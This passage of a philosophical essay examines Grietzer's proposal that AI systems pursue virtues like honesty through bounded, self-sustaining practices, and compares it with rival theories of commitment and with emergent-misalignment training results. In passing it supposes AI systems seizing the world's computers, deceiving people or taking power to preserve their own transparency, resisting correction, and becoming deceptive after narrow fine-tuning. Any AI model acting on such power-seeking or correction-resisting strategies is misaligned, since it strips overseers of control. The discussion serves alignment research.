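A practice often leaves out the most effective ways to promote it, as with the mathematician who could have spent her year lobbying. Grietzer thinks this restriction is useful because people committed to a practice then try to influence its future mainly by contributing good work, and the community builds on the contributions that succeed. He contrasts this with a world in which scientists spread what they believe to be true through propaganda, threats, bribery and fraud. He cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's paper *On Fraud* for the claim that scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably behave this way.

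An invented example shows what the restriction protects. A scientist is convinced of 100 claims, of which 70 are true. Her colleagues' checks let through 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If she submits honest evidence for all 100, her colleagues accept 63 true claims and 6 false ones, so 91% of what they accept is true. If she fakes evidence good enough to pass every check, they accept all 100 claims, of which only 70% are true.

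The benefit shrinks as her judgement improves. If 99 of her convictions were true, the checks would block about ten true claims and have a one-in-five chance of letting the false one through, so honest submission would delay a good deal of knowledge to prevent a single error. Grietzer accepts that an optimiser able to simulate the whole future of a civilisation might not need this filter. His argument is therefore strongest for agents whose judgement is fallible, as everyone's is at present.

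Grietzer also argues that totals such as "overall philosophical excellence" make little sense outside the practice. Someone who thinks Aristotle's achievements are the greatest in philosophy and tries to maximise the total would have to decide whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece, and whether the thousandth copy counts as much as the first. Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers. A philosopher deciding what to write next can ignore them, because she only needs to compare possible futures of the one tradition she belongs to.

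### Where mathematics ends

The restriction works only if it is clear which actions belong to the practice, a problem Grietzer raises himself. We can ask whether a mathematician who proves a theorem with pen and paper is doing mathematics when she picks up the pen, takes the bus to her office, or buys amphetamines to help her concentrate. An AI system working on a proof might open a programming tool, search the web for new papers, or seize the world's computers for more processing power. If seizing computers counts as part of doing mathematics, then a commitment to promoting mathematics mathematically would not prevent it.

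MacIntyre's account does not settle such cases. He counts farming and chess as practices, but not planting turnips or tic-tac-toe, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as vague about the boundary. *Moral education at work*, a paper on his concept, defends this flexibility because it allows profitable work to count as a practice without anyone having to decide who is a practitioner. That helps when asking whether a job can be worthwhile, but it is a problem when the boundary is supposed to limit what a powerful system does.

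Grietzer expects practices to have natural boundaries, much as organisms do, although there may be several good places to draw them. He also suggests pairing each practice with a *support practice* that looks after its resources and surroundings, such as building offices for mathematicians or providing therapy for couples. A good therapist's work has its own standards, including letting the couple run their own relationship.

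But support practices have the same problem. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist on Mars that harvests the Earth for computing power to help one couple better. It might still treat the couple faultlessly. To rule this out, he relies on the virtues, asking that the therapist work kindly, honestly, peacefully and with respect for everyone else. So most of the safety in his proposal has to come from the virtues, even though his detailed argument is about mathematics.

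### Kindness and honesty as practices

Corfield had already suggested in 2007 that Tao's remarks might apply beyond mathematics. Corfield wrote that replacing "mathematical" with "political-ethical" in them gives something close to MacIntyre's moral realism. MacIntyre explained virtues as the qualities people need to achieve the internal goods of practices. Grietzer instead treats each virtue as a practice in its own right.

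Grietzer calls kindness and honesty *adverbial practices*, because they have no field of their own and shape how people do everything else, such as teaching, trading or arguing. He gives two reasons for calling them practices. First, somebody devoted to kindness wants herself and others to be kind in future, but will try to bring this about only by kind means. Second, he thinks some kind means are effective and create further opportunities for kindness when they succeed.

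In mathematics, the best work is also roughly the most fruitful, as long as people stick to mathematical actions. Honesty isn't limited to a particular set of actions, so Grietzer adds a rule for choosing among all the actions available.

### A decision rule with two limits

The rule gives each action a value that is the sum of two parts. One part depends on how honest the action itself is, and has an upper limit. The other depends on how much honesty the agent can expect in her own later actions, and has a lower upper limit. Let h(a) be the honesty of an action a, and H(a) the expected total honesty of her later actions. With limits of 10 and 3, the value is

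V(a) = min(h(a), 10) + min(H(a)/10, 3).

The numbers and the exact form of the formula are illustrative. Grietzer requires only that both parts be bounded, with the part about the future bounded more tightly.

Suppose the accountant finds an error that overstated last year's profits. She could report it bluntly to everybody at once, which would make it harder for her to work with her colleagues. She could report it to the board with a plan for correcting the books, though a few people would learn of it later than they should. Or she could hide it, win a promotion, and keep honest books in a much bigger job for the rest of her career.

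| Option | h(a) | H(a) | Value of the act | Value of later honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report it bluntly | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Report it with a plan | 8 | 50 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Hide it and win promotion | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The accountant reports the error with a plan, giving up one point of present honesty to gain two points from later honesty. An agent who maximised H(a) would hide the error, because 1,000 is far more than 50. Raising the 1,000 to a million would give that agent an even stronger reason to hide it, but would make no difference to the accountant. Since later honesty is worth at most three points to her, she never gives up more than three points of present honesty for any future benefit.

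Grietzer mentions a fuller version with a third part for the honesty of other people's later actions. This part seems necessary because he describes the commitment as promoting honesty in oneself and others. With only two parts, the accountant would have no reason to care whether her report encouraged or frightened her colleagues, unless this affected her own conduct.

The rule is also Grietzer's answer to a problem in AI safety. A system whose goal was to maximise its own transparency over its lifetime might deceive people, or even seize power, to stop them from making it less transparent. A simple ban on lying might also fail, because a capable system could evade or remove it. He would rather have a system that values being transparent now, takes modest steps to remain so, and would not deceive anyone for the sake of future transparency.

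### When no option does well on both counts

Suppose the board is corrupt, so reporting with a plan is no longer possible, and a blunt report would end the accountant's career. Reporting the error is then worth 9 + 0 = 9 and hiding it is still worth 3, so she reports it and loses her job. She never does the honest bookkeeping that the promotion would have made possible. The loss is small if such choices are rare, but if they come up every month, the firm will soon have no honest accountants, even though each of them followed the rule.

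The material efficacy condition for virtues is supposed to rule this out. Grietzer calls an act *excellently kind* if it is both very kind and very good at promoting kindness. The condition is that such an act is almost always available. It therefore depends on the agent's circumstances, and no decision rule can make it true.

The rule doesn't always forbid dishonesty. If the accountant were under threat and could only hint at the truth, her most honest option might be worth 2 + 0, and she would hide the error instead, since that would be worth 3. Lowering the limit on the value of later honesty would prevent this, but would also make her less flexible elsewhere. With a limit of 0.5, she would prefer the blunt report to the plan, by 9.5 to 8.5. Grietzer does not say how to set the limits, a choice that would matter a great deal for an AI system.

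In a footnote, he also gives a much weaker version of the condition, which requires only that switching from the rule to direct maximisation isn't necessarily a winning strategy in the long run. That could be true even if honest people usually lost. His argument needs the stronger version, in which good options are almost always available, but he asserts this for kindness and honesty without measuring it.

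### An illustration of growth and decay

Small differences in how effectively good acts lead to more good acts can have large effects. In the following invented example, a community starts with 100 honest acts, and each act leads on average to either 1.05 or 0.95 honest acts in the next round.

| Round | 1.05 further acts each | 0.95 further acts each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 163 | 60 |
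| 25 | 339 | 28 |
| 50 | 1,147 | 8 |

After 50 rounds, the growing community has about 150 times as many honest acts per round as the shrinking one. If a campaign added 1,000 honest acts to the shrinking community at the start, the growing community would still overtake it in the 24th round, and by the 50th the shrinking community would have only about 85 honest acts. So it could be a mistake to promote honesty in ways that make honest acts less likely to spread, even if they produce a lot of honesty at first. Real growth would eventually slow, since people can perform only so many acts.

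Chance matters too, especially for small groups. If the number of further acts follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with an average of 1.05, the line of acts started by a single honest act dies out about 91% of the time. With 100 independent starting acts, the chance that every line dies out is about 1 in 19,000. A commitment that can sustain itself in a large community may therefore fail in someone who holds it alone.

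The arithmetic is the same for any kind of act, including bribes. Nobody has measured the average for honesty, and the material efficacy condition does not strictly require it to be above 1, since honest acts could be the best available way to promote honesty even in a community where honesty is declining.

### Pressures that change what agents want

Grietzer expects such commitments to last because agents keep learning. People repeat what has worked for them, reinforcement learning strengthens the actions that score well, and successful organisations grow. These processes can change an agent's aims while it is pursuing them. Grietzer intends the framework to apply at scales from the training of a language model to whole societies.

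In his example, a government sets up a secret police force to protect democracy by finding and killing anti-democratic agitators. The government raises the force's budget whenever it convincingly reports finding one. The force then benefits from convincing reports, whether or not the agitators are real, and the larger it grows, the more it can distort what the government does. By trying to protect democracy, the government has strengthened a body with its own interests.

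If the government instead promoted democracy democratically, for example by organising fair local elections, success would have the side effect of strengthening the people who are good at running fair elections. More generally, Grietzer argues that a quality such as honesty can apply to every part of an agent and every step of a plan. Learning reinforces honesty when an honest step succeeds, but it reinforces dishonesty when a dishonest step succeeds in producing more honesty later.

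AI researchers have a related worry about *mesa-optimisers*, parts of a trained system that pursue their own aims and may take control of the whole. Grietzer suggests that practices are what remains when this process ends. One part takes over the system, then one of that part's own parts takes over, and so on, until every part applies the same standard as the whole and further takeovers change nothing.

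This is a good argument against pursuing an end by means that contradict it. But the contrast in the example depends partly on what the government rewards. If it paid election officials according to turnout, they would have a reason to invent voters, even though their task was democratic. The chatbot scored for honesty has the same problem. Promoting x x-ingly removes the conflict between means and end, but it doesn't ensure that the result is x rather than something that only looks like x.

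Competition is a further threat. *Aligning to Virtues*, a post by another writer, proposes virtues such as integrity, honour and kindness as targets for AI systems, because people would also want them in politicians. A commenter objected that a system committed to playing fair would lose to one willing to use any means. Grietzer could answer that fair dealing attracts partners and that cheats have trouble cooperating. This is often true when agents meet repeatedly and can recognise one another, but much less so when a single betrayal can decide the contest. The argument from selection therefore supports honesty only in environments where honesty is already an advantage.

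### Whether a consequentialist could use the same rule

If honest means are the best way to promote honesty, someone who cares only about the total amount of honesty could also adopt the accountant's rule. Philosophers call such a person a sophisticated consequentialist. She judges everything by its results, but expects better results if she doesn't calculate them in every case.

Grietzer largely accepts this. He argues that a government which wanted to maximise democracy should, on consequentialist grounds, return to ordinary democratic practice. He concedes that one can describe choices made within a practice as maximising some utility function, though an unnatural one. He still objects that the consequentialist needs a total to maximise, and that such totals become arbitrary outside the practice.

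The two agents would behave differently when the rule gives bad results. The accountant still reports the error when a blunt report would end her career, whereas the consequentialist has a reason to make an exception. Grietzer thinks the accountant's behaviour is better, because an agent that would do anything for future kindness is probably pursuing something other than what we mean by kindness.

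An agent also has reason to distrust apparent exceptions. Suppose one case in 1,000 is a genuine exception, and she always recognises it but also mistakes 1% of ordinary cases for exceptions. Then only about 9% of the cases that look like exceptions really are. She would do better to keep to the rule unless genuine exceptions matter far more than mistakes. A consequentialist can use this argument too, so it doesn't show that valuing honesty for itself is more rational. The practical difference is that the accountant's commitment doesn't depend on remembering the argument or being persuaded by it each time.

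### Circumstances that are not ordinary

All these claims hold only in ordinary circumstances. Grietzer gives the example of a billionaire who promises to give $100 billion to mathematics research if Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, does some long division by hand. Long division is a mathematical action, and here it would do more for mathematics than any theorem, but nobody would call it excellent mathematics. One such counterexample does little to weaken the claims, because the condition requires only a rough match.

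Ordinary circumstances can also change for a whole field at once. In mathematics, AI systems now solve problems that mathematicians once thought beyond their reach. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their field's goals and values. Leiden University (2026) presents the Leiden Declaration, a joint statement of principles about AI in mathematics, under the heading "Mathematics is rooted in human understanding".

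These developments could separate qualities that used to go together. Suppose an AI system proves a strong theorem by a correct argument that no person can follow. The proof scores high on rigour and strength but low on exposition and insight. It may lead to little further work if only people build on it, but to a great deal if other AI systems do, and people won't understand most of that work either. There could then be two self-promoting standards, one that includes human understanding and one that does not, and the material efficacy condition would not favour either.

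A powerful AI system is also more likely than a person to have options outside the ordinary range. Most mathematicians, for example, never have the option of seizing the world's computers, so their commitments have not been tested against that temptation. The evidence from human practices is therefore weakest for the systems and situations that most worry alignment researchers.

### Whether machines would have excellences of their own

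A reader objected that Grietzer's essay does not discuss the nature of machines, and asked what it would mean for a machine to "machine machinically". If a machine's nature is to optimise, the formula becomes "optimise optimisation optimally", which gives no guidance. If machines have some other excellence, Grietzer would need to say what it is and why it would resemble human virtue. The reader added that training human virtues into a machine overrides its own way of working, much as a fraudulent scientist overrides the methods of science.

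Part of this objection has a good answer. An AI system can take part in mathematics without a practice native to machines, just as a child can play chess without one native to children. What makes mathematical work fruitful depends largely on mathematics. Grietzer can also say that training creates a system's dispositions, so there may be no earlier way of working for training to override.

The question is harder to answer for the virtues, because human ethics includes more than one idea of what virtue requires. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on trade-offs between the well-being of AI systems and their safety, points out that Aristotelian ethics has accounts of both the flourishing of rational agents and the traits appropriate to inherently subordinate ones. An AI system trained on the virtues of a free citizen might resist correction where one trained on the virtues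 of a good assistant would accept it, though both could describe themselves as acting honestly and respectfully.

Kindness may also spread differently among AI systems than among people. Among people, kind acts lead to more kind acts through gratitude, imitation and reputation. An AI system's dispositions can spread because a company makes more copies of it, and they can disappear when the company trains a replacement. A kind act by such a system will lead to more kind acts by later systems only if its developers notice and reward it.

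## Whether sustainable commitments form a distinct class

Grietzer claims that the values able to sustain a commitment are a type of natural abstraction, but the two ideas are defined separately. The natural latent conditions concern what observers can learn from several parts of the world, while the material efficacy condition concerns whether acts that show a quality bring about more of it. The comparison below is new analysis, not a summary of Grietzer's or Wentworth's arguments.

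### Four test cases

| Quality | Would many kinds of mind form the concept? | Do acts that show it lead to more of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | No |
| A clique's private code | No | Yes |
| Kindness | Plausibly | Plausibly |
| Vengefulness | Plausibly | Plausibly |

A natural latent need not meet the material efficacy condition. Temperature is one example. The temperature of a gas in a sealed, insulated box lasts whether or not anyone cares about it. When people act on temperature, they often make further action of the same kind less likely, because someone who has just heated a room has less reason to heat it again.

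Left-handedness is a slightly fairer test than temperature because it is a quality of actions. A film of someone's week and another made a year later would both show which hand she writes with. But writing a letter with her left hand doesn't make its readers left-handed, and probably has little effect on which hand she uses the next day. Her acts resemble one another because they share a cause in her nervous system. The natural latent conditions involve only probabilities, so we cannot use them to distinguish this case from one where each act helps to cause the next.

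Suppose five friends at a boarding school answer every favour with an insult instead of thanks, and tease anyone who forgets. A good insult invites a better one, and newcomers who want to belong soon join in. The insults also have merits that the friends can judge separately, such as wit and timing. The code seems to meet Grietzer's condition, though other groups are unlikely to invent it.

An anthropologist who spent a term at the school could still learn the code, because any week of the friends' conduct would reveal it. Two anthropologists who made the same predictions about the clique could probably translate each other's concept of it. But people who have never met the clique may not form the concept, because a natural latent always belongs to a particular system, and minds will converge on it only if they encounter that system or others like it.

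Kindness is a better candidate for both properties, since people nearly everywhere depend on help and can return it. This argument is only plausible, though, because nobody has tested kindness for either property.

### How strong the effect has to be

A quality can promote itself too weakly to be a natural latent. Suppose each act in a firm is either honest or dishonest, and the next act is honest with probability 0.55 after an honest act and 0.45 after a dishonest one. Honest acts are then the best way to get more honest acts. Compared with a dishonest act, each honest act adds 0.1 to the expected number of honest acts at the next step, 0.01 at the step after that, and about 0.11 over all later steps.

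Yet knowing whether one act was honest leaves 0.993 bits of uncertainty about the next, out of a possible 1. Grouping the acts into batches helped with the loaded die but does not help here, because the influence of any one act almost disappears after three more acts.

If the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the uncertainty falls to 0.08 bits, and the honesty of one act is close to a natural latent between that act and the next. This partly supports the idea that a concept is natural because it can sustain a commitment. When honesty strongly sustains itself, an observer who wants to predict the firm has good reason to form the concept. But the observer would have the same reason if the firm stayed honest only because a strict owner checked every entry.

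*Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* is an earlier post with the same two-limit decision rule as Grietzer's essay. It calls a property self-promoting if an action with more of the property reliably raises the total amount expected from the agent's later actions. According to the post, reinforcement learning can produce this effect only if the property is enough of a natural abstraction that rewarding some instances makes the agent more likely to produce new ones.

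This makes self-sustaining values natural abstractions almost by definition, but in a weaker sense than Wentworth's. The weaker sense only requires a learner to generalise correctly from examples that somebody else has chosen, which a newcomer to the clique can do after a few days of teasing.

The post adds a requirement that has no counterpart in the theory of natural latents. If acting on a value takes resources, acting on it must also tend to bring in resources. Someone who dreams of great acting could become President of the United States first and let the best directors come to her afterwards. Or she could start in a regional theatre, where good performances build the skills and reputation she needs to work with better directors. Her ambition can sustain itself only if the theatre route roughly makes up for not seeking power first. We could know that many minds share the concept of good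 acting without knowing whether the theatre route does this.

Neither definition implies the other. Left-handedness is easy for many observers to recognise but does not spread through left-handed acts. The clique's code spreads through insults but is known only at one school. The qualities Grietzer describes are better understood as the overlap between two classes than as a type of natural abstraction. The overlap could still be important, particularly if the qualities in it shared something else, such as being good.

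### Vices that sustain themselves

Vengefulness is the main obstacle to that hope. In a blood feud, each killing gives the victim's relatives a reason to kill someone in return. The concept is also easy to arrive at independently, since any agents that can be harmed and can remember who harmed them may retaliate. Revenge can show qualities people value separately, such as courage and loyalty to the dead. Curry and colleagues counted avenging a relative's death among family values.

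An avenger could follow Grietzer's decision rule by changing only the quality it refers to. She would take revenge now and make some effort to raise sons who will take it later. She would not make peace for ten years to prepare a greater revenge, just as the accountant would not hide an error to gain a longer career of honest bookkeeping.

In his essay in The Gradient, Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" can also promote themselves, though he gives no example. He therefore accepts that influencing a practice only through attempts at excellent work may not stop the worst interventions from doing harm. So something other than sustainability must explain why people should sustain kindness rather than vengefulness.

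One possible explanation is that vices destroy what they depend on. This works fairly well for lying, because a lie deceives only people who expect the truth, and a community of habitual liars would stop believing one another. It works less well for revenge, because two families can continue a feud indefinitely if each raises enough children to adulthood to replace everyone it loses.

Another possibility is that good qualities support one another and vices do not. *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs* says that the values trained into an AI system should be in harmony with one another and with its training for useful abilities. But harmony rules out vengefulness only if kindness is already one of those values. Although it clashes with kindness, vengefulness fits well with courage, family loyalty and a concern for reputation, and these traits can reinforce one another much as the human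 goods in Boyd's cluster do.

Grietzer also suggests a more practical safeguard. In an appendix on reinforcement learning, he proposes using a trained model as the basis for a new scoring system, provided that human experts judge the new system to capture the concept better, and then repeating the process. This is sensible, but the experts must already be able to tell better versions of kindness from worse ones. They also need to catch mistakes early, because a mistaken version of a value will be harder to remove if it sustains itself than if it fades.

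### Whether people agree about virtues

Richard Ngo thinks agreement among people is one reason to train AI systems in virtues. His proposal draws on a standard division in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) illustrates this with the example of someone who obviously needs help. A utilitarian would point to the well-being that helping produces, a deontologist to a moral rule that requires it, and a virtue ethicist to the fact that helping would be charitable.

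In *Aligning to Virtues*, Ngo looks for an alignment target that would not set off struggles for power. An AI system that pursues outcomes has a reason to gain power, which brings it into conflict with people who reject its aims or do not trust it. Fixed rules are safer but inflexible, because an action that is harmless when one system does it may be very harmful when a million do. An obedient system can do enormous harm on behalf of whoever controls it, so people will fight to control it.

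Ngo thinks virtues avoid much of this. Someone with a rule against lying may still mislead people, whereas an honest person tries to make sure others have understood her correctly. Honest agents can also trust one another and give one another reasons to stay honest, which is close to Grietzer's idea that honesty promotes honesty. People who disagree about whether a politician achieves good results tend to agree much more about which virtues the politician has. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) also argues for a focus on virtues. Ngo admits that virtues leave an AI system more room for judgement, which makes it harder to tell whether its training has worked.

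Several readers doubted that the agreement is real. One suspected that people agree about virtues because the words are vague, and asked whom a kind system would be kind to, what a dutiful one would have a duty to, and whether "honour" included the sort that leads to killings. Another said that people agree on the words but disagree enormously about how to apply them. A third worried that people can easily interpret virtue words to suit themselves. Someone who wants to attack an opponent can decide the opponent has broken his word and call the attack justice.

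The objection about honour is serious. In a feud, a man who avenges his brother and a man who refuses to may both say they acted honourably, and an AI system trained to be honourable might learn from either. But if people agree about which politicians are honest, vagueness alone cannot explain Ngo's observation about politicians. Researchers could test this by giving people detailed descriptions of acts and comparing how far they agree on whether each act was honest with how far they agree on whether it was right. The two players' disagreement about fair pay for unequal work suggests that agreement would be weaker for fairness.

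Another commenter accepted that people agree about virtues but explained the agreement differently. People now depend on one another, so anyone who ignores shared norms suffers for it. It is also currently hard to improve the world by the standard of one virtue without improving it by the standards of others. The commenter expects advanced AI to weaken both effects, because people will be able to live without one another's cooperation and to create things that rate very differently by the standards of different virtues. If this is right, mutual dependence now sustains people's commitment to the virtues, and their commitment to kindness could fade even if they kept the concept.

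### Commitment as an act of will

Some philosophers also think that something other than a commitment's content makes it binding. Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, gives the example of Harry, who is in hospital, heavily sedated, with a full bedpan and no nurse in sight. A woman in a casual relationship with him might think that emptying the bedpan is the nurses' job. If she has committed herself to him, she may feel that she has a special reason to empty it.

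Chang argues that no belief, desire or plan can explain this change. In her view, a commitment is an act of will by which a person makes something a reason for herself, much as one can invent a word and stipulate its meaning. The act need not be conscious or deliberate. It differs from a promise because nobody else has to accept it or even know about it.

Chang thinks people can commit themselves to almost anything, including serial murder. The content of a commitment limits only what it can justify. Some reasons, such as the reason not to cause unnecessary suffering, do not depend on anyone's will. A commitment can determine what someone has most reason to do when these *given* reasons do not settle it, but can never override them when they do. A gangster who commits himself to shooting a rival in the knees may have a stronger reason to do it than before, but he still has most reason not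 to.

This account is compatible with Grietzer's, because Chang explains where the reasons come from and Grietzer explains what makes a commitment last. Her examples also give his account some support. When a woman has been committed to Harry for years, he comes to rely on her, and his expectations give her further reasons to stay. Someone committed to a dead magician or a character in a novel has created no such expectations, and Chang remarks that these commitments come and go easily.

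A commitment that lasts although acting on it changes almost nothing would be evidence against Grietzer. One could compare people who pray alone for decades with people whose religious practice brings them friends, skills and responsibilities. If those who prayed alone kept going just as reliably, a steady will might be enough to sustain a commitment. The comparison would be hard to make, because the two groups would need to start out equally devout and prayer might also change the person who prays.

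Schaab (2019) objects in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* that Chang makes commitments too easy to escape. If a person can drop a commitment just by an act of will, a woman who decides to leave the bedpan may have dropped hers in doing so. She could then never fail to live up to it, and a reason that nobody can fail to follow hardly counts as a reason. Chang clearly believes that people can fail, since she describes a wife who remains committed to a husband she despises, although the wife may be disposed to ignore his interests. But Schaab is right that Chang needs to say how this wife differs from one who has given up her commitment.

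Schaab himself answers that people who commit themselves hold themselves accountable. He adapts an idea of the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who considers a man standing on a woman's foot. If she demands that he move, he can ignore her, but he is free to stay only if she withdraws the demand. Similarly, someone committed to a career in philosophy can neglect the commitment or release herself from it, but neglect leaves her open to blame, including her own.

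On this account, some commitments can never be valid. Holding anyone accountable presupposes that people have equal standing to make demands on one another. Slavery denies this standing, so committing to enslave someone cannot create a reason to do it. Schaab accepts that people can still commit themselves to other wrong acts. But even the limit on slavery concerns whether a commitment is valid rather than whether it lasts, since a slaveholder may pursue an invalid commitment for life.

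Schaab's account would be a rival explanation of why commitments last only if we added the claim that accountability keeps people to them. It would then predict that people who blame themselves after a lapse return to a commitment more often than people who don't, whatever the commitment is. Grietzer's account predicts that the content of the commitment matters too, and that people return more often to commitments that earlier good acts have made easier to keep.

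### Plans, resolutions and agreements

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, has argued since the 1980s that plans are useful because people do not keep reconsidering them. Someone who has decided to spend Saturday at the coast can book a room and invite a friend because she does not reconsider the decision every morning. This stability matters to agents who have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with other people and with their future selves.

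Richard Holton applies a similar idea to temptation. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes a resolution as an intention a person forms to withstand desires she expects to have later, as when a smoker resolves to quit. He defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily. A resolution in this sense is close to a commitment as defined at the start, an intention together with a second intention to protect it.

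Plans and resolutions can have almost any content that fits with a person's beliefs and other plans, so an assassin can be as resolute as a nurse. One could test this view against Grietzer's by following two groups who have made equally firm resolutions, one to practise the piano every day and the other to take a daily vitamin tablet. Practice makes people better at the piano and gives them more to play, whereas taking a tablet has no similar effect. If Grietzer is right, the pianists who keep going should need less resolve as the months pass. If only firmness matters, the two groups should keep their resolutions equally well, after adjusting for the extra time and effort that practice takes.

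Bratman also describes *self-governing policies*, which are intentions to treat certain desires as reasons when deciding what to do. Chang considers these the closest existing idea to her own but thinks they involve pretence, because a clear-headed person should not treat a desire as a reason unless it already is one, in which case the policy did not make it one. This is a good objection to using such policies to explain where reasons come from, though Chang acknowledges that this was not Bratman's aim. It does not show that the policies are any less effective at helping people keep their commitments.

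Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher of social life, starts from commitments that people make together. If two people are walking together and one strides off without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Gilbert explains this by a *joint commitment* to walk as a pair, which neither can normally end alone. People can jointly commit to nearly anything, including robbing a house.

Others disagree about who can end a commitment between two people. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, uses "commitment" for an obligation that either person can cancel, whereas only the recipient of a promise can cancel it. In Molina's example, a couple, Paula and John, have agreed to be sexually faithful. While the agreement lasts, Paula owes John her fidelity and he may blame her for an affair, but she can end the obligation by telling him that she no longer accepts it.

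If Molina is right about couples, the obligation alone cannot explain why some of them stay faithful for forty years, since either partner could have ended the obligation on any day. Something must have kept them from wanting to, and one plausible explanation is that their relationship grew deeper through acts of trust. Gilbert's joint commitments are harder to leave, so they could explain more of why couples stay faithful.

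Removing the other party would help distinguish an agreement from a practice that sustains itself. Suppose the accountant and her business partner have agreed to keep honest books, and the partner retires and releases her from the agreement. Her standards should begin to slip if only the agreement kept her honest. But if years of honest work have brought her clients who value it and colleagues who share her habits, she should carry on much as before.

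### Learned expectations of what is appropriate

The rival that would explain the most is a theory of social norms from a group based mainly at Google DeepMind. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models people as something like language models that have absorbed a culture. On this theory, people act by completing patterns, in effect answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They don't need to have fixed preferences or calculate which option would be best.

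Other people's reactions keep these patterns in place. An earlier version of the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), calls behaviour normative when a widely conventional pattern of sanctioning favours it. Sanctions here include anything that encourages or discourages behaviour, from prison to a frown. Norms can be explicit, such as laws, or implicit, such as how close to stand in conversation. People follow implicit norms out of habit and often cannot explain them.

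Leibo and colleagues hold that the content of norms is largely arbitrary, and that different societies often have opposite norms that work equally well. On this view, almost any norm could last. The clique's code fits the theory well, since the friends insult one another because that is what members do, and they tease anyone who doesn't. The theory would explain the accountant's honesty in the same way. She learned how a person like her keeps the books, and her colleagues' reactions confirmed it.

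They argue that their theory is simpler than theories in which people maximise some reward, because it does not need to specify the rewards in advance. They do not deny that incentives affect behaviour, but think that pattern completion can explain those effects too. Because their theory can explain why almost any norm lasts, it gives little indication of which norms will last longest, and that is what Grietzer wants to explain.

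The survey of 60 societies also suggests that content is not entirely arbitrary, since the ethnographers recorded no general condemnation of helping relatives or returning favours. But local expectations could easily explain why the societies differed over details, such as whose cattle one may steal. Grietzer's account might explain why nearly every society has some norm of returning favours, and the theory of appropriateness might explain why the norm takes a particular form in each place.

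An experiment could separate the two influences. Researchers would put people into small groups to play a long online game and give each group a rule, such as lending out a tool before using it. In half the groups, following the rule would earn players more tools to lend, while in the other half players would receive the same number of tools whether or not they followed it. Within each half, players in only some groups could praise and criticise one another. After fifty rounds, the researchers would start paying players to break the rule.

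If Grietzer is right, groups in which lending leads to more lending should keep to their rule longer, even without praise or criticism. If the theory of appropriateness is right, groups that can praise and criticise should keep to it longer, even when lending does not lead to more lending. Gradually replacing the players with newcomers would show whether a rule can outlast the people who first resolved or agreed to follow it.

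The researchers could test whether sustainable commitments are also natural abstractions by letting hundreds of groups invent their own rules without contact between them. If the rules that many groups invented also lasted longest, the overlap between shared concepts and sustainable ones would be more than a coincidence. A rule that players must take revenge might well be both widely invented and long-lasting.

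## What training experiments show about lasting dispositions

Experiments on language models are a good source of evidence about which dispositions last, because researchers can give a model a disposition, train it for something else, and measure how much of the disposition is left. They can't easily do this with feuding families or religious orders.

### Four conditions for training

In an appendix to his essay in The Gradient, Grietzer adapts the material efficacy condition to reinforcement learning. A rating system, probably a language model, would score each action for some quality x, and the total reward for x would be capped. He thinks a model could learn from this training to promote x x-ingly if four conditions hold.

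- *Generalisation*: rewarding some acts high in x makes others more likely in new situations.
- *Self-supply*: if acting on x takes resources, it must also tend to bring them in, as starting in a regional theatre does for the aspiring actor.
- *Joint improvement*: the model can keep getting better at every ability that training must reward without losing x. Grietzer's example is an engineering manager. The most effective managers may be ruthless, but a nice one can keep improving because there are many nice techniques to master.
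- *Better ratings*: developers can repeatedly use the trained model to build a rating system that human experts prefer, the safeguard mentioned earlier.

Self-supply is easy to confuse with generalisation, which concerns how a reward changes the model. In self-supply, the model stays the same but its act changes its circumstances, as when an accountant's honest report brings in clients who want honest books.

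### Narrow training with broad effects

The first striking evidence about generalisation came in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained finished models further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code. The models also began to give harmful advice and behave deceptively on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores fell by 0.35 and 0.30 on two health tests, as one would expect, but they also fell by 0.27 to 0.46 on three tests unrelated to health.

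A model could learn either a narrow lesson from the medical examples, to give bad medical advice, or a general one, to behave badly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a model towards the narrow lesson in a similar task by varying its learning schedule. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training examples as well and behaved better elsewhere. The general lesson therefore seems easier to learn through training, though a different kind of search might still find the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues could also predict a model's scores on particular test questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning, so the misbehaviour seems to depend partly on distinctions the model had already learned.

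Changes that training makes to a model's character may be less stable than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misbehaving models that seemed to recover almost immediately after training on a few good examples. The quick recovery depended largely on the lengths of the answers in the training data. When the lengths matched, further training could make the models misbehave and recover repeatedly. A model that seems to have changed its character may partly have learned to write longer or shorter answers.

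Training a model to misbehave in one narrow area does not always make it misbehave more broadly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach the open model gpt-oss-20b to answer certain harmful requests or to cheat at coding tasks. Severe emergent misalignment stayed near zero in both cases.

### Rewarding good conduct

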